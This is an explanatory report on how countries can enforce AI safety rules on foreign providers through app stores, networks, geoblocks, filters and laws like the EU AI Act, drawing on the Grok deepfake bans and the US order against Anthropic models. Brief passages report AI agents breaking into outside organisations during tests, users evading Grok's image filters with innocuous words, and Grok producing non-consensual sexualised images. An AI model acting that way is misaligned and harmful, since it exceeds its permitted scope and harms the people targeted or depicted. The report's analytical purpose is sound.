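# Can a country enforce its own safety rules on foreign AI at the point of access?

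## What does it mean to enforce a national rule at the point of access?

Most countries use artificial intelligence that companies in other countries build and run. According to Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer in *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, the firms behind the most advanced systems are based in the United States, China, France and very few other countries. A government anywhere else that wants a safety rule to bind such a model usually has no laboratory to inspect and no training run to license. Enforcement at the point of access means applying the rule where the country's own people and firms reach the model, by checking what users send, checking what comes back, or deciding who may connect.

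The regulating state is the country that wants its rule to apply. The provider is the company that runs the model and sells or gives access to it, and the home state is the country where the provider has its seat. A deployer is a firm or public body that builds the model into its own product or work, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot. The interface layer is every point between the user and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its answers) where someone can check, change or refuse a request or an answer.

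### The path of one request

Suppose a student in Nairobi types a question into a chatbot app from an American provider. The app came from Apple's or Google's app store, which has a separate catalogue for each country. A government can therefore act before anyone sends a request, by pressing the store to drop the app from its country's catalogue. Most such services also have a website, which the student could still open in a browser.

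To send the question, the phone needs the network address of the provider's server, a number that equipment along the way uses to deliver data. The phone finds this address by looking up the service's name in the domain name system, the internet's directory. The student's mobile operator usually answers that lookup, and on a government's order it can refuse to answer or drop all traffic to the address. Every packet of data also carries the sender's address. Network operators assign their customers addresses from known blocks, so a server can usually estimate which country a visitor is in.

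A network operator carrying traffic between a phone and a foreign AI service cannot read the user's question, because the app and the server encrypt their traffic with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. The server proves its identity with a certificate, and the two ends agree on a secret key. Anyone in between can usually still see which server the phone has contacted, when, and how much data passes. A state that wants to filter questions in transit must first find a way around that encryption.

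A virtual private network (VPN) hides the destination too. The phone encrypts its traffic again and sends it to a VPN company's server, perhaps in Amsterdam, which passes it on. The operator in Nairobi sees only a connection to the VPN, and the AI provider sees a visitor who appears to be in the Netherlands.

The question may pass through other machines on its way to the provider. Many websites route their traffic through a delivery network such as Cloudflare, which absorbs attacks and speeds up loading. An employer may send its staff's questions through a gateway, a server that can log, filter or refuse them. If the student is using a bank's assistant instead of the provider's own app, the question goes first to the bank, which reads it, adds its own instructions and forwards the result under the bank's account. A relay also forwards questions, but it buys or pools accounts to resell access,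 and the provider never learns who the user is.

The question then reaches the provider's application programming interface (API), which software uses to send requests to a model and receive its answers. Here the provider can read the text, look up the account, and check the user's apparent country, age and payment details. It may also run a guard model, a separate, usually smaller model that classifies requests or answers as allowed or not.

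The API sends the request to a data centre, which may be in a third country and may belong to a cloud company. Processors there hold the model's weights, often many billions of numbers set during training, and use them to compute the answer piece by piece. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, so some of a model's safeguards are in the weights themselves. The answer then passes through any output filter and returns over the encrypted connection to the app, which can add a label before displaying it.

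| Control point | Who runs it | What a state can seek there | Does the operator see the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| App store, search engine | Mostly Apple and Google | Removal of the app or link | No |
| Network operator | Domestic telecoms company | A block on the service's name or address | No |
| Payment service | Banks and card companies | An end to payments from the country | No |
| Delivery network | Companies such as Cloudflare | An end to service for the site | Often |
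| Gateway | Employer, public body or the state | Logging, filtering, refusal | Yes, if users' software connects to it |
| Deployer's server | Domestic firm or public body | Filters, labels, age checks | Yes |
| Provider's API | The provider, usually abroad | Filters, age checks, a block on the country | Yes |
| Data centre | The provider or a cloud company | Records, or a halt, if it is on national territory | Depends on the contract and set-up |
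| Weights | The provider, or anyone with a copy | Retraining | Not applicable |

The operators that a state can most easily command see the least of how people use a foreign AI. A telecoms company, for example, holds a national licence but sees only network addresses. The AI provider sees everything but is based abroad.

Deployers are the useful exception, since they are local and handle the text. Hacker and colleagues base their argument about smaller states on this. A regulator can punish a firm on its own territory without foreign cooperation. They also expect many competing deployers, because building on a model costs far less than training one, and each would have a reason to object when a rival ignores the law. That expectation is a market forecast, and the argument covers only people who reach the model through a local firm, not a student who opens the provider's own app.

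### Making a rule and enforcing it

A state's power to make rules about conduct abroad is much wider than its power to enforce them. The European Union's AI Act, for example, covers providers that place a system on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers providers and deployers in other countries if someone uses the system's output in the Union. Both provisions are in the Act's scope article, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

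Enforcement depends on whether a state has people to prosecute or assets to seize on its own territory. To collect a fine from a company with neither staff nor property there, the state must persuade a foreign court to enforce it, and courts commonly decline to enforce another country's penalties. Extradition rarely helps, because treaties normally require the act to be a crime in both countries.

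Britain has had trouble collecting fines under its Online Safety Act, which requires websites to protect users from illegal and harmful material. Companies had paid two of the eleven fines that the regulator, Ofcom, had imposed since March 2025, its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026. Four of the sites had blocked British visitors and three were running unchanged, according to an account from the political site Guido Fawkes reproduced in Tsai (2026), *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, quotes Dawes as accepting that if foreign courts resist, at some point "we won't be able to recover that money". Byrne, a lawyer for the American message board 4chan, which is in dispute with Ofcom, reads the testimony as surrender. A US federal court had already remarked, without deciding the point, that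 4chan could seek the protection of American courts if Ofcom tried to enforce a judgment there.

Britain has had more success restricting access than collecting fines. The four sites that blocked British visitors still owe money, but they no longer serve the people the law protects. Griffiths (2026) explains in *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, that blocking British visitors also shields a site from Ofcom's strongest domestic tool, a court order that cuts off a service's British income or blocks the service entirely. Ofcom can seek such an order only while a breach continues, and a site that blocks British visitors ends the breach even if it never pays its fine. Griffiths suggests that Parliament allow these orders for non-payment alone. Enforcing them would rely on companies within reach of British courts and would not require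 an American court's help.

The home state has a more direct hold on the provider. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), legal commentators regarded a recent American action as the first use of export controls against access to a running model. Earlier controls had covered shipments of chips or transfers of weights. An administrative order was enough to withdraw the model, and the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. The provider's own government can therefore also give orders at the API where a regulating state wants its rule to apply, and the provider will find those orders much harder to ignore.

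### Which rules the interface can carry

Only some safety rules can work at the point of access, even if everyone cooperates. A fair test is whether a person who saw only the requests, answers and account details could tell that someone had broken the rule.

Limits on answers pass the test most easily, because the forbidden content is in the text or the picture. Age limits pass if the account carries reliable evidence of age. Labelling rules also pass, because an app or a deployer can add the notice before the output reaches the user. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary of the EU's 2026 amendments, lists duties to disclose that a user is dealing with a chatbot and to label deepfakes.

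Rules on data handling can be partly enforced at the point of access. A gateway can strip names from a request or stop it from leaving the country, but once the text reaches the provider, later traffic does not show whether the company has kept it, copied it or trained on it.

A country cannot check at the point of access whether a company is meeting duties on how it trains, tests and guards its models. The EU, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and attaches extra obligations, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares this threshold with a since-revoked American one and an emerging British code, and finds that all three depend on training compute and none attaches a duty to inference, the running of a finished model. A model's answers cannot reveal how much compute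 its training took, or whether the company tested it for dangerous abilities before release or protects its weights from theft. A state can require paperwork on these matters as a condition of entering its market, but it then relies on the documents and whoever checks them, and uses the interface only to allow or block access.

Some rules fall between these groups because they require an outcome that a company can achieve in several ways. One example is the EU's new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Recital 12 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists acceptable safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse, and giving people a way to report misuse. Only the later items in this list are part of the interface, but an inspector with an ordinary account can test the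 result without knowing which safeguard produced it.

A filter at the point of access can recognise nudity, and perhaps a real face, but it cannot detect from the image whether the person shown consented. A provider must therefore either collect proof of consent or refuse all nude images of real people, including those the person would have agreed to.

### Three measures of success

Governments and their critics often disagree about whether a rule "works" because they have different results in mind. Three are worth keeping apart.

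Provider compliance means that the company running the model does what the rule requires for users in the regulating country. Withdrawal is a special case because it ends both the breach and the service.

Coverage is the share of ordinary use that passes a point where someone applies the rule. Ordinary use means use by people who make no special effort to get around the rule. Coverage depends heavily on which uses are counted in the total. A filter on the most popular chatbot may cover most of a country's AI use but very little of the use that worried the legislature.

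Resistance is whether the rule stops a determined user who is willing to spend an evening and a little money on a VPN, a relay or a downloaded model. Ansari finds that most of the twenty mechanisms surveyed for governing models in use already have working commercial foundations, but that they are ready only for cases where the deployer cooperates and the user has low to medium skill.

How hard a rule must be to evade depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. A rule that chatbots must identify themselves does nearly all its good if it covers nine conversations in ten. A rule meant to keep instructions for a biological weapon from everyone fails if even one capable person gets them. Most rules fall in between, and making them harder to evade is useful even if many people still manage it.

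Measures to enforce a ban on sexual images can differ widely. In January 2026, after people had used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised pictures of women and children, Malaysia and Indonesia banned it altogether, and the Philippines became the third country to do so, SpaceDaily reported. Amid the backlash, X, the social network that carries Grok, announced that the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing for any user, including paying subscribers. X would also "geoblock" the generation of such images, refusing users who appeared to be in a country where they are illegal, according to a company statement quoted by DW.

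By X's own account, that is compliance. Coverage of ordinary use on X is also high, since Grok refuses someone in such a country who simply asks for the picture. Resistance is poor because the geoblock depends on where the user appears to be, which a VPN changes, and a user whom Grok refuses can go to another tool.

Other tools are easy to find. On the morning of 2 December 2026, when the EU ban took effect, nine of the ten most-visited "nudifier" sites, which undress people in uploaded photographs, still opened in Germany and Italy. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026), an investigation with Benjamin Shultz, also tested ten sites with a photorealistic picture of an invented person. None rejected the picture on content grounds, eight began to undress the person without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. These results are from the ban's first day, and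 a test with an invented person cannot show that a site broke the law in that instance. They do suggest that the sites rely on checkboxes in which users declare that they have consent.

The most-visited sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, and visitors needed no VPN. Coverage was therefore also poor across all use of tools for undressing photographs, and looks high only among Grok's users. Intermediaries would have to close that gap. Mantzarlis found that the sites relied on Cloudflare and Google. On the day the ban began, the Commission sent questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* says that app stores are often the main way users get such apps. If these companies act, casual users will find the tools much harder to reach.

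Enforcement at the point of access is harder when people can run the model themselves. At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model that they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone with the hardware can download and run. The EU's legislators did not try to close that route completely. For systems not built for the purpose, they require safeguards against foreseeable misuse that is possible "without requiring significant technical modification", which leaves out someone who reworks a downloaded model at home. The ban on use applies to deployers, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, so a member state has to rely on its criminal law against them.

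## What can a foreign provider change for one country?

A company that runs one model worldwide can still apply different rules in each country by changing the checks its servers make before and after the model runs, without changing the weights. X, for example, promised to refuse certain images only where they are illegal.

### How a country rule works

Suppose Kenya required AI services to refuse requests for sexual images of real people and to record each refusal. When the student in Nairobi sends a request, the provider's server looks up the network address in a location database. It may compare the result with the phone number or payment card on the account. If they indicate different countries, the provider has to choose between them, and a cautious company would apply the stricter country's rule.

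The server then uses the country to select a policy, usually a table of settings that lists the features available in each country, the minimum age, any notices, and the kinds of content to filter. Someone at the company has to fill in the table, and so has to decide what each country's law forbids.

Next, a guard model scores how likely the request is to break the rule, say from 0 to 1, and the server refuses the request if the score is above a threshold. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 daily requests are for a forbidden image. At a threshold of 0.8, the filter might stop 70 of them and wrongly refuse 50 harmless requests. At 0.4, it might stop 95 and wrongly refuse 600. A provider can set a lower threshold for a stricter country, but users there will have more harmless requests refused.

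Finally the server acts on the result. It can refuse the request, let it through and log it, or alter the exchange by giving the model an extra instruction, blurring a picture or adding a label. With pictures the provider needs to score the output too, because innocent words can produce a forbidden image. X and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that users had got past Grok's safeguards in December 2025 with words such as "paint" and "floss", according to the commissioner's report on an investigation under the country's privacy law for businesses, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026).

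Errors in locating users and filtering requests compound. If the provider places 95 percent of a country's users correctly and the filter stops 90 percent of forbidden requests, the rule stops about 86 percent of those requests (0.95 × 0.90), assuming the two kinds of error are unrelated. The figure falls further if the company forgot to install the check on any app or website.

### What each location signal shows

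| Signal | What it establishes | Where it errs |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Where the connection appears to enter the public internet | VPNs, company networks, roaming phones, out-of-date databases |
| Phone number | The country that issued the number, and that the user can receive a code on it | People who moved and kept their number; rented numbers |
| Payment card | The country of the bank that issued the card | Migrants, students abroad, prepaid and virtual cards; free users have no card on file |
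| Identity document | Name, date of birth and sometimes nationality | Forged or borrowed documents; a document does not show where its holder is now |
| Device location | Where the device is, often to within metres, from satellites, phone masts and nearby Wi-Fi networks | Users who refuse permission or run software that fakes a position |

Providers start with the network address to work out which country a user is in, because it is the only location information that comes with every request. This works less well for software that reaches the model through an API. If a Kenyan bank runs its chatbot from a data centre in Ireland, the provider sees an Irish address for every Kenyan customer. The provider can make the bank promise to apply Kenyan rules, but it cannot verify for itself where the bank's customers are.

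A card or a document is harder to fake than an address, though often not by much. In January 2026 X restricted some of Grok's image features to paying subscribers, partly so that it could identify people who abused them. Henry Ajder, a British specialist in deepfakes, told Fortune (2026) that this reason was unconvincing because false details and temporary payment methods are easy to use.

### From Yahoo to online gambling

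The French Yahoo case of 2000 produced an early and unusually careful estimate of how well a website could tell which country its visitors were in. Two French organisations, the League Against Racism and Antisemitism and the Union of Jewish Students, sued because Yahoo's American auction site offered Nazi objects, which are a crime to display in France. In May a Paris judge, Jean-Jacques Gomez, ordered Yahoo to make access to the auctions impossible. Yahoo replied that no technical means could do this, and the court appointed three consultants, including Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers.

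The County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000) sets out how the consultants estimated that Yahoo could match about 70 percent of French users' addresses with certainty to a provider in France. France's association of internet access providers told them that 20.57 percent of connections went through providers whose addresses could not be recognised as French, which left about 79 percent that could. A survey had found that 87 percent of people who connected from home used a member of the association. Multiplying 79 percent by 87 percent gives 69 percent. This calculation treats every customer of a non-member as unrecognisable, so the true figure was probably somewhat higher.

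The most conspicuous failures to locate users involved AOL's French customers, who appeared to be in Virginia because AOL used an American company's network. Infosplit, one of the companies offering to locate users for Yahoo, could not place them either. Large firms carried their staff's traffic through private networks, so an employee seemed to be wherever the traffic left the network. Some people used "anonymizer" sites, forerunners of today's VPNs.

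For users whose addresses did not show their location, the consultants suggested a sworn declaration of nationality, stored in a small file on the user's computer. Religion News Service (2000) reported the consultants' estimate for the combined measures as 90 percent. The added 20 points depended on users declaring their nationality truthfully when doing so would deny them something they wanted. The consultants also warned that even the 70 percent might not last, since private networks were spreading, access providers were becoming more international, and users cared more about privacy.

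The consultants also ran into the filtering problem. Yahoo could hide an object from French visitors if its seller had described it as Nazi, but could not recognise one that its seller had described differently. The consultants mentioned a more radical option, which was for the search engine to refuse any French query containing the word "Nazi". That would have been easy to build, but it would also have blocked searches for history books that used the word.

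Judge Gomez noted that Yahoo already recognised French visitors well enough to show them French advertisements, The New York Times reported. In November he gave the company three months to comply. Yahoo ended up removing the items from yahoo.com, according to Le Menestrel, Hunter and de Bettignies in *Internet e-ethics in Confrontation with an Activists’ Agenda*, so the French rule also changed what Americans could buy.

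Location checks can become much better when a licence depends on them, as they did in online gambling. The American Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 leaves states free to allow online betting within their borders if their rules include age and location checks "reasonably designed" to keep out minors and people outside the state. When New Jersey opened its market in 2013, a network address was not precise enough to locate bettors, because someone just across the river in Philadelphia might use the same access provider as someone in New Jersey. Operators therefore located each device from nearby Wi-Fi networks and phone signals, looked for software that faked a position or controlled the computer remotely, and repeated the check during play. In the early weeks, they wrongly refused many people who were in New Jersey.

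Location-checking companies publish the number of attempts they have blocked, but these counts are little evidence of accuracy because nobody can count the people who got through unnoticed. The gambling rule is also easier to enforce than a chatbot rule, because a casino must identify its customers anyway and a cheat who wins has to collect the money through an account in a real name. Most users of a free chatbot have given only an email address. A country could require checks for AI as strict as those for gambling, but then everyone, including people with no interest in the forbidden content, would have to share their exact location or install extra software.

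### What providers have already built

Ansari gives the most systematic account of the controls companies have for running models. The survey covers twenty controls, and Ansari rates each on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means a major provider already has the commercial basis for the control in production. "Near-term" means the control needs roughly two to three years of further work, "requires R&D" means five to ten years, and "speculative" means the control exists only as an idea.

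Fifteen of the twenty controls have the top rating, including output filters, account identification, regional restrictions, rate limits and customer suspension. Of the other five, two are near-term, two need research and one is speculative. These lower-rated controls mostly involve proof. For example, companies can filter an answer today, but cannot easily give an outsider a mathematical proof of which model produced it. A top rating does not mean that a regulator could rely on the control. A second rater checked seven of the twenty ratings, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

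The regional settings that Ansari documents, from company documentation of May 2026, mostly govern where the model runs:

- Anthropic lets a customer choose between processing in the United States and processing anywhere.
- Google offers regional connections with their own quotas, and for other companies' models on its platform it logs requests only on those regional connections.
- Amazon controls access to models region by region, but also offers profiles that spread requests over several regions.
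- OpenAI lets eligible customers choose a region for a project. It also keeps a list of countries where it allows access.

Only OpenAI's list of countries sorts people by where they are. The other settings help a bank that must keep its data in a certain region, but they don't apply a Kenyan rule to Kenyan users. Even for the bank, they show where the provider admitted and routed a request but don't prove which physical processors handled it.

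Filter settings come closer to what a regulating state needs. Google lets a deployer choose among five blocking levels for each of four categories: hate speech, dangerous content, harassment and sexually explicit material. Its filters for child abuse images and personal data are fixed. Amazon sells a configurable filter, OpenAI offers a free classifier that the deployer's software must call, and Anthropic applies its own policy on its servers. A law that told deployers to "use the provider's filter" would therefore have different effects depending on whose model they chose.

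Ansari then rates how well each of the twenty controls holds up against people with different roles and resources. Thirteen are adequate against a casual user, six against a moderately skilled user, and three against a user with a state's resources. For deployers who want to break the rules, the corresponding numbers are nine, two and none. Seventeen controls are inadequate against a state-level deployer, which can run a model on its own machines without the provider's filters, logs and quotas. These ratings are judgements based on documents and earlier research, so they do not measure how often an attack would succeed.

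Most countries regulating a foreign chatbot deal with a cooperative company and a mixed population of users. For these countries, the drop from thirteen to six matters more than the zero at the far end.

### When the rule depends on nationality

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, a US company, to suspend access to two new AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national. The export control directive covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not apply the order selectively, so it switched off both models for every customer and kept its other models running. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had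 sent the directive.

Anthropic understood that the government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards against misuse in hacking. The company considered the finding narrow and disagreed with the order, but complied.

The company could have followed an order to block users abroad fairly easily the same evening by refusing connections from addresses outside the United States. This would have missed some VPN users but kept the models running for most Americans. A network address does not show citizenship, however. A Canadian engineer in Seattle and an American colleague at the next desk connect from the same office, possibly through the same account, while an American on holiday in Rome connects from a foreign address.

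Identity documents are of limited help in sorting users by nationality. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5*, Anthropic had updated its privacy policy that month so that it could ask some users for a driver's licence or passport, but the checks were unlikely to bring the model back. An ordinary American driver's licence does not prove citizenship, since people of other nationalities hold them too. A passport does, but many Americans have none, and the country has no national identity card. American export rules also generally treat permanent residents like citizens, so a company may need to see immigration papers to sort people correctly.

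The problem is worse for business customers. A software firm may call the model from its own tools, which its staff and clients then use. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises companies to trace every internal tool and automated agent that could pass a request to the models, and to work out which foreign nationals could use the models, even indirectly. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, from another law firm, notes that global firms might have to sort staff by citizenship when deciding who may use which tool.

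The government eased the restriction in a way that avoided checking individuals. In late June it let Anthropic release Mythos to more than a hundred American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the controls had been relaxed and that Fable would return worldwide (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A provider can enforce a list of approved organisations because each has a contract and an account, but this leaves each organisation to check its own people.

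A foreign provider's ability to apply a country's rule depends partly on how the rule is drafted. The French order of 2000 covered French nationals as well as people connecting from France, and the court's experts could offer nothing better than a sworn declaration for the nationals. A provider can check where a user is, with known errors, but if the rule depends on who the user is, it must either collect documents from everyone or apply the rule to everyone.

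### Grok, country by country

People in Turkey could still use Grok after the country acted against it in 2025. On 9 July, a court in Ankara blocked some of the chatbot's posts on X on the grounds that they insulted the president, the founder of the republic and religious values. The authorities had identified about 50 posts, according to the legal scholar Yaman Akdeniz in Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok*. Blocking individual posts is an established practice on social networks because each post has its own web address, but it does not stop a chatbot from generating new answers. xAI said that it had also acted to ban hate speech, which is a change to the service itself.

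Indonesia temporarily blocked the whole Grok service on Saturday 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed on Sunday. Malaysia's regulator had already sent notices to X and xAI demanding stronger safeguards, but found that their replies relied mainly on users reporting abuse. It said access would stay blocked until effective safeguards were in place, according to an Associated Press report carried by Michigan Public, *Malaysia, Indonesia become first to block Musk's Grok over AI deepfakes* (2026).

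X announced its limits on images of real people, including the geoblock, on 14 January. The wording quoted by DW, "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", let the company choose where the geoblock applied. TechSpot (2026) reported that Britain was one of those places.

Journalists tested the limits within a day. Taylor Wessing's *Ofcom investigates X's Grok as scrutiny of deepfakes and nudification tools increases* (2026), a law firm's summary, cites reports that on the morning of 15 January users could still make images of real people in swimwear in Britain, France and Belgium. Outsiders could not tell whether Belgium was missing from X's table of countries or the filter had failed there. The British result is stronger evidence of a failed filter, because X had said that the geoblock applied in Britain.

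Part of the trouble was that users could reach the same image generator in several ways. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada lists three: the Grok chatbot inside X, the Grok account that replies to public posts, and a separate app and website. X's announcement of the geoblock covered only the first two, but an "Edit Image" button on X's pictures sent users to the separate website. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a non-profit research group, said he could upload a photograph to the website's image tool and have the person put in a bikini, as quoted by Matthews (2026). But xAI told the Canadian regulator that it had also applied its measures to the app and website on 14 January.

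Two days after the announcement, The Guardian reported that it had made short videos of real women stripped to bikinis and posted them on X, apparently without any moderation. Reuters then ran a larger test for *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), in which nine reporters gave Grok prompts, some of which made clear that the person in the picture did not consent. According to a summary by Malwarebytes, a security company, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82 percent) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67 percent) in a second round five days later. Rival systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts, so filters good enough to stop them were already in use elsewhere. The test measured Grok's safeguards as a whole and cannot isolate the geoblock, but it suggests that locating users was the smaller problem, since even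 a perfectly accurate geoblock would have left British users with a weak filter.

Ordinary use of Grok did change after X's first restrictions. AI Forensics found people in minimal clothing in over half of the Grok images it sampled from the last week of December, and in close to 10 percent of those from 13 and 14 January. Figures for the later period come mainly from the companies. X told the Canadian regulator in March that "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" had fallen by about half. The Commissioner could not tell what total this referred to, and xAI gave no figures for the separate app and website. In June the Commissioner concluded that the companies had not demonstrated that their safeguards worked. That month International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found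 explicit material still on the platform.

A Dutch court has issued a ban that depends on where the person in an image lives, which no location signal can show. On 26 March 2026 the Amsterdam District Court prohibited Grok from undressing people who live in the Netherlands without their explicit consent. It set a penalty of €100,000 a day for each of three companies, up to €10 million each. According to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026), the companies' lawyers had categorically denied in a letter dated 6 March that Grok could make such images of real people. Three days later Offlimits, the Dutch foundation that brought the case, used Grok to make a sexualised video from a photograph of a real person, and Grok did not check for consent.

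This rule applies wherever the user is. Someone in Brazil can upload a photograph of a woman in Utrecht, and nothing in the request shows where she lives. The ban covers only Dutch residents, but Offlimits (2026), which won the case, concludes that Grok may no longer offer the function anywhere in the world because it does not check where the people in the photographs live. A filter also cannot detect whether they consented, so in practice the narrow order pushes the company towards refusing these requests worldwide. The judge saw little hardship in this, noting that companies whose safeguards worked as they claimed would never have to pay.

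## Why would a foreign provider comply rather than leave?

A provider that can apply a country's rule may still refuse, or may stop serving the country. In 2023 OpenAI changed ChatGPT to return to Italy after an order from the Italian data protection authority, the Garante. Two years later the Chinese company DeepSeek told the Garante that European law did not apply to it. Both cases arose under the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so the law's wording does not explain the difference.

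### What the laws ask of a company abroad

The EU's AI Act can apply when a system's output is used in the Union, so a firm in Nairobi that ranks job applicants for an employer in Lyon could fall under it without an office or server in Europe. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, this rule covers AI systems, meaning finished products, but not bare models. A regulator would probably learn about the Kenyan firm from the employer in Lyon, and it can punish the employer too.

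Foreign providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, must also have an authorised representative inside the EU. The provision in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* requires them to appoint one in writing before they put a model on the EU market. The representative keeps the model's technical documents and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The office therefore has someone in the EU to contact, but not necessarily any of the provider's assets to seize, because the representative may be a specialist firm hired for the purpose.

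The strongest remedy is removal from the market, but the provider has to carry it out. According to *Article 93* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The article gives it no power over app stores or network operators. The pressure to comply comes from the fines in *Article 101*, which reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million.

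South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users. A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a domestic representative if it passes 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) in total yearly revenue, 10 billion won in yearly revenue from AI services, or a million daily users in Korea. The maximum fine for ignoring this duty is 30 million won (about $20,000), too little to matter much to a company of that size.

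Vietnam's AI law, which took effect on 1 March 2026, requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to have a contact point in the country. If a system must pass certification before use, its provider needs a commercial presence or an authorised representative there.

| Law | Applies in December 2026 | Does not apply yet |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties on newer models; powers to demand documents, test models, request withdrawal and impose fines | Duties on models released before August 2025, which have until August 2027 |
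| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Bans on certain practices | Most duties, until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Duties on safety, labelling and representatives | Fines, which the government has suspended for at least a year |
| Vietnam's AI law | Duties on new systems | Duties on older systems, until March 2027, or September 2027 in health, education and finance |

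A 2026 amendment set the European dates for high-risk systems, Xinhua reported in *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

### Which powers the EU has used

According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office could only engage informally with model providers until 2 August 2026. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected companies to have already appointed a representative and prepared their documents, and that it put extra questions to those whose models pose systemic risk.

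OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that received requests (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Their agents had broken into outside organisations during tests that summer. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026).

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents, because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, so an accidental break-out is a poor fit. Whether the Act applies may depend on whether the models were already on sale. If the lawyers are right, the EU can impose a large fine for what a model does to customers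 but cannot fine a provider for what it does before release.

By early December the Commission had not announced any fine or any withdrawal of a general-purpose model. Its capacity was modest but is growing. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies including OpenAI and DeepSeek. Since July the office has also been the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. A chatbot like ChatGPT therefore faces one regulator under the Act instead of 27.

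### The provider's choice

Companies can comply, leave, or try to keep serving a country from somewhere beyond its reach. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, set out these options as moves in a game between governments and firms. A simple inequality captures the choice between complying and leaving. Let V be the yearly profit that the provider makes in the country, C the yearly cost of complying there, and P the cost of the precedent, meaning what the provider expects to lose when other governments demand the same. Complying beats leaving if

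V > C + P

A provider can also stay and ignore the rule. If it expects to lose F from fines and blocking by doing so, it does better to comply only if F > C + P. A state that cannot collect fines can threaten little except a block, so F is roughly V multiplied by the chance that the state imposes the block and the block works.

In an invented example of a large market, V is €800 million, C is €60 million and P is €200 million. The provider gives up €260 million (C plus P) to keep €800 million, so it stays. Ignoring the rule would be worse than complying if the provider sees a 50% chance of a €600 million fine, because the expected loss is €300 million.

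In a small market, access might be worth €8 million to the provider (V) and compliance might cost €3 million (C). The precedent still costs a lot, say €20 million, because a concession to a small country can encourage large countries to demand the same. The provider would spend €23 million to keep €8 million, so it leaves or ignores the rule.

If larger countries already have the same rule, P falls to nearly zero, and the provider can keep €8 million by spending €3 million to comply. A small state therefore does better to copy a rule than to invent one. It still needs a believable threat to block the service. If the provider sees a one-in-four chance of an effective block, it expects to lose only €2 million by ignoring the rule, less than the €3 million it would spend to comply.

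### OpenAI and DeepSeek

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It said, among other objections, that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on the data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, so any national authority could act against it directly. The company blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored access on 28 April. By then it had published a fuller privacy notice, given Europeans a form to object to the use of their data for training, and added a screen where Italian users confirmed that they were adults or had a parent's consent.

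These changes cost OpenAI little and did not change the model's weights. The Garante also wanted people to be able to correct false statements about themselves, but OpenAI said this was technically impossible for the time being and offered deletion instead.

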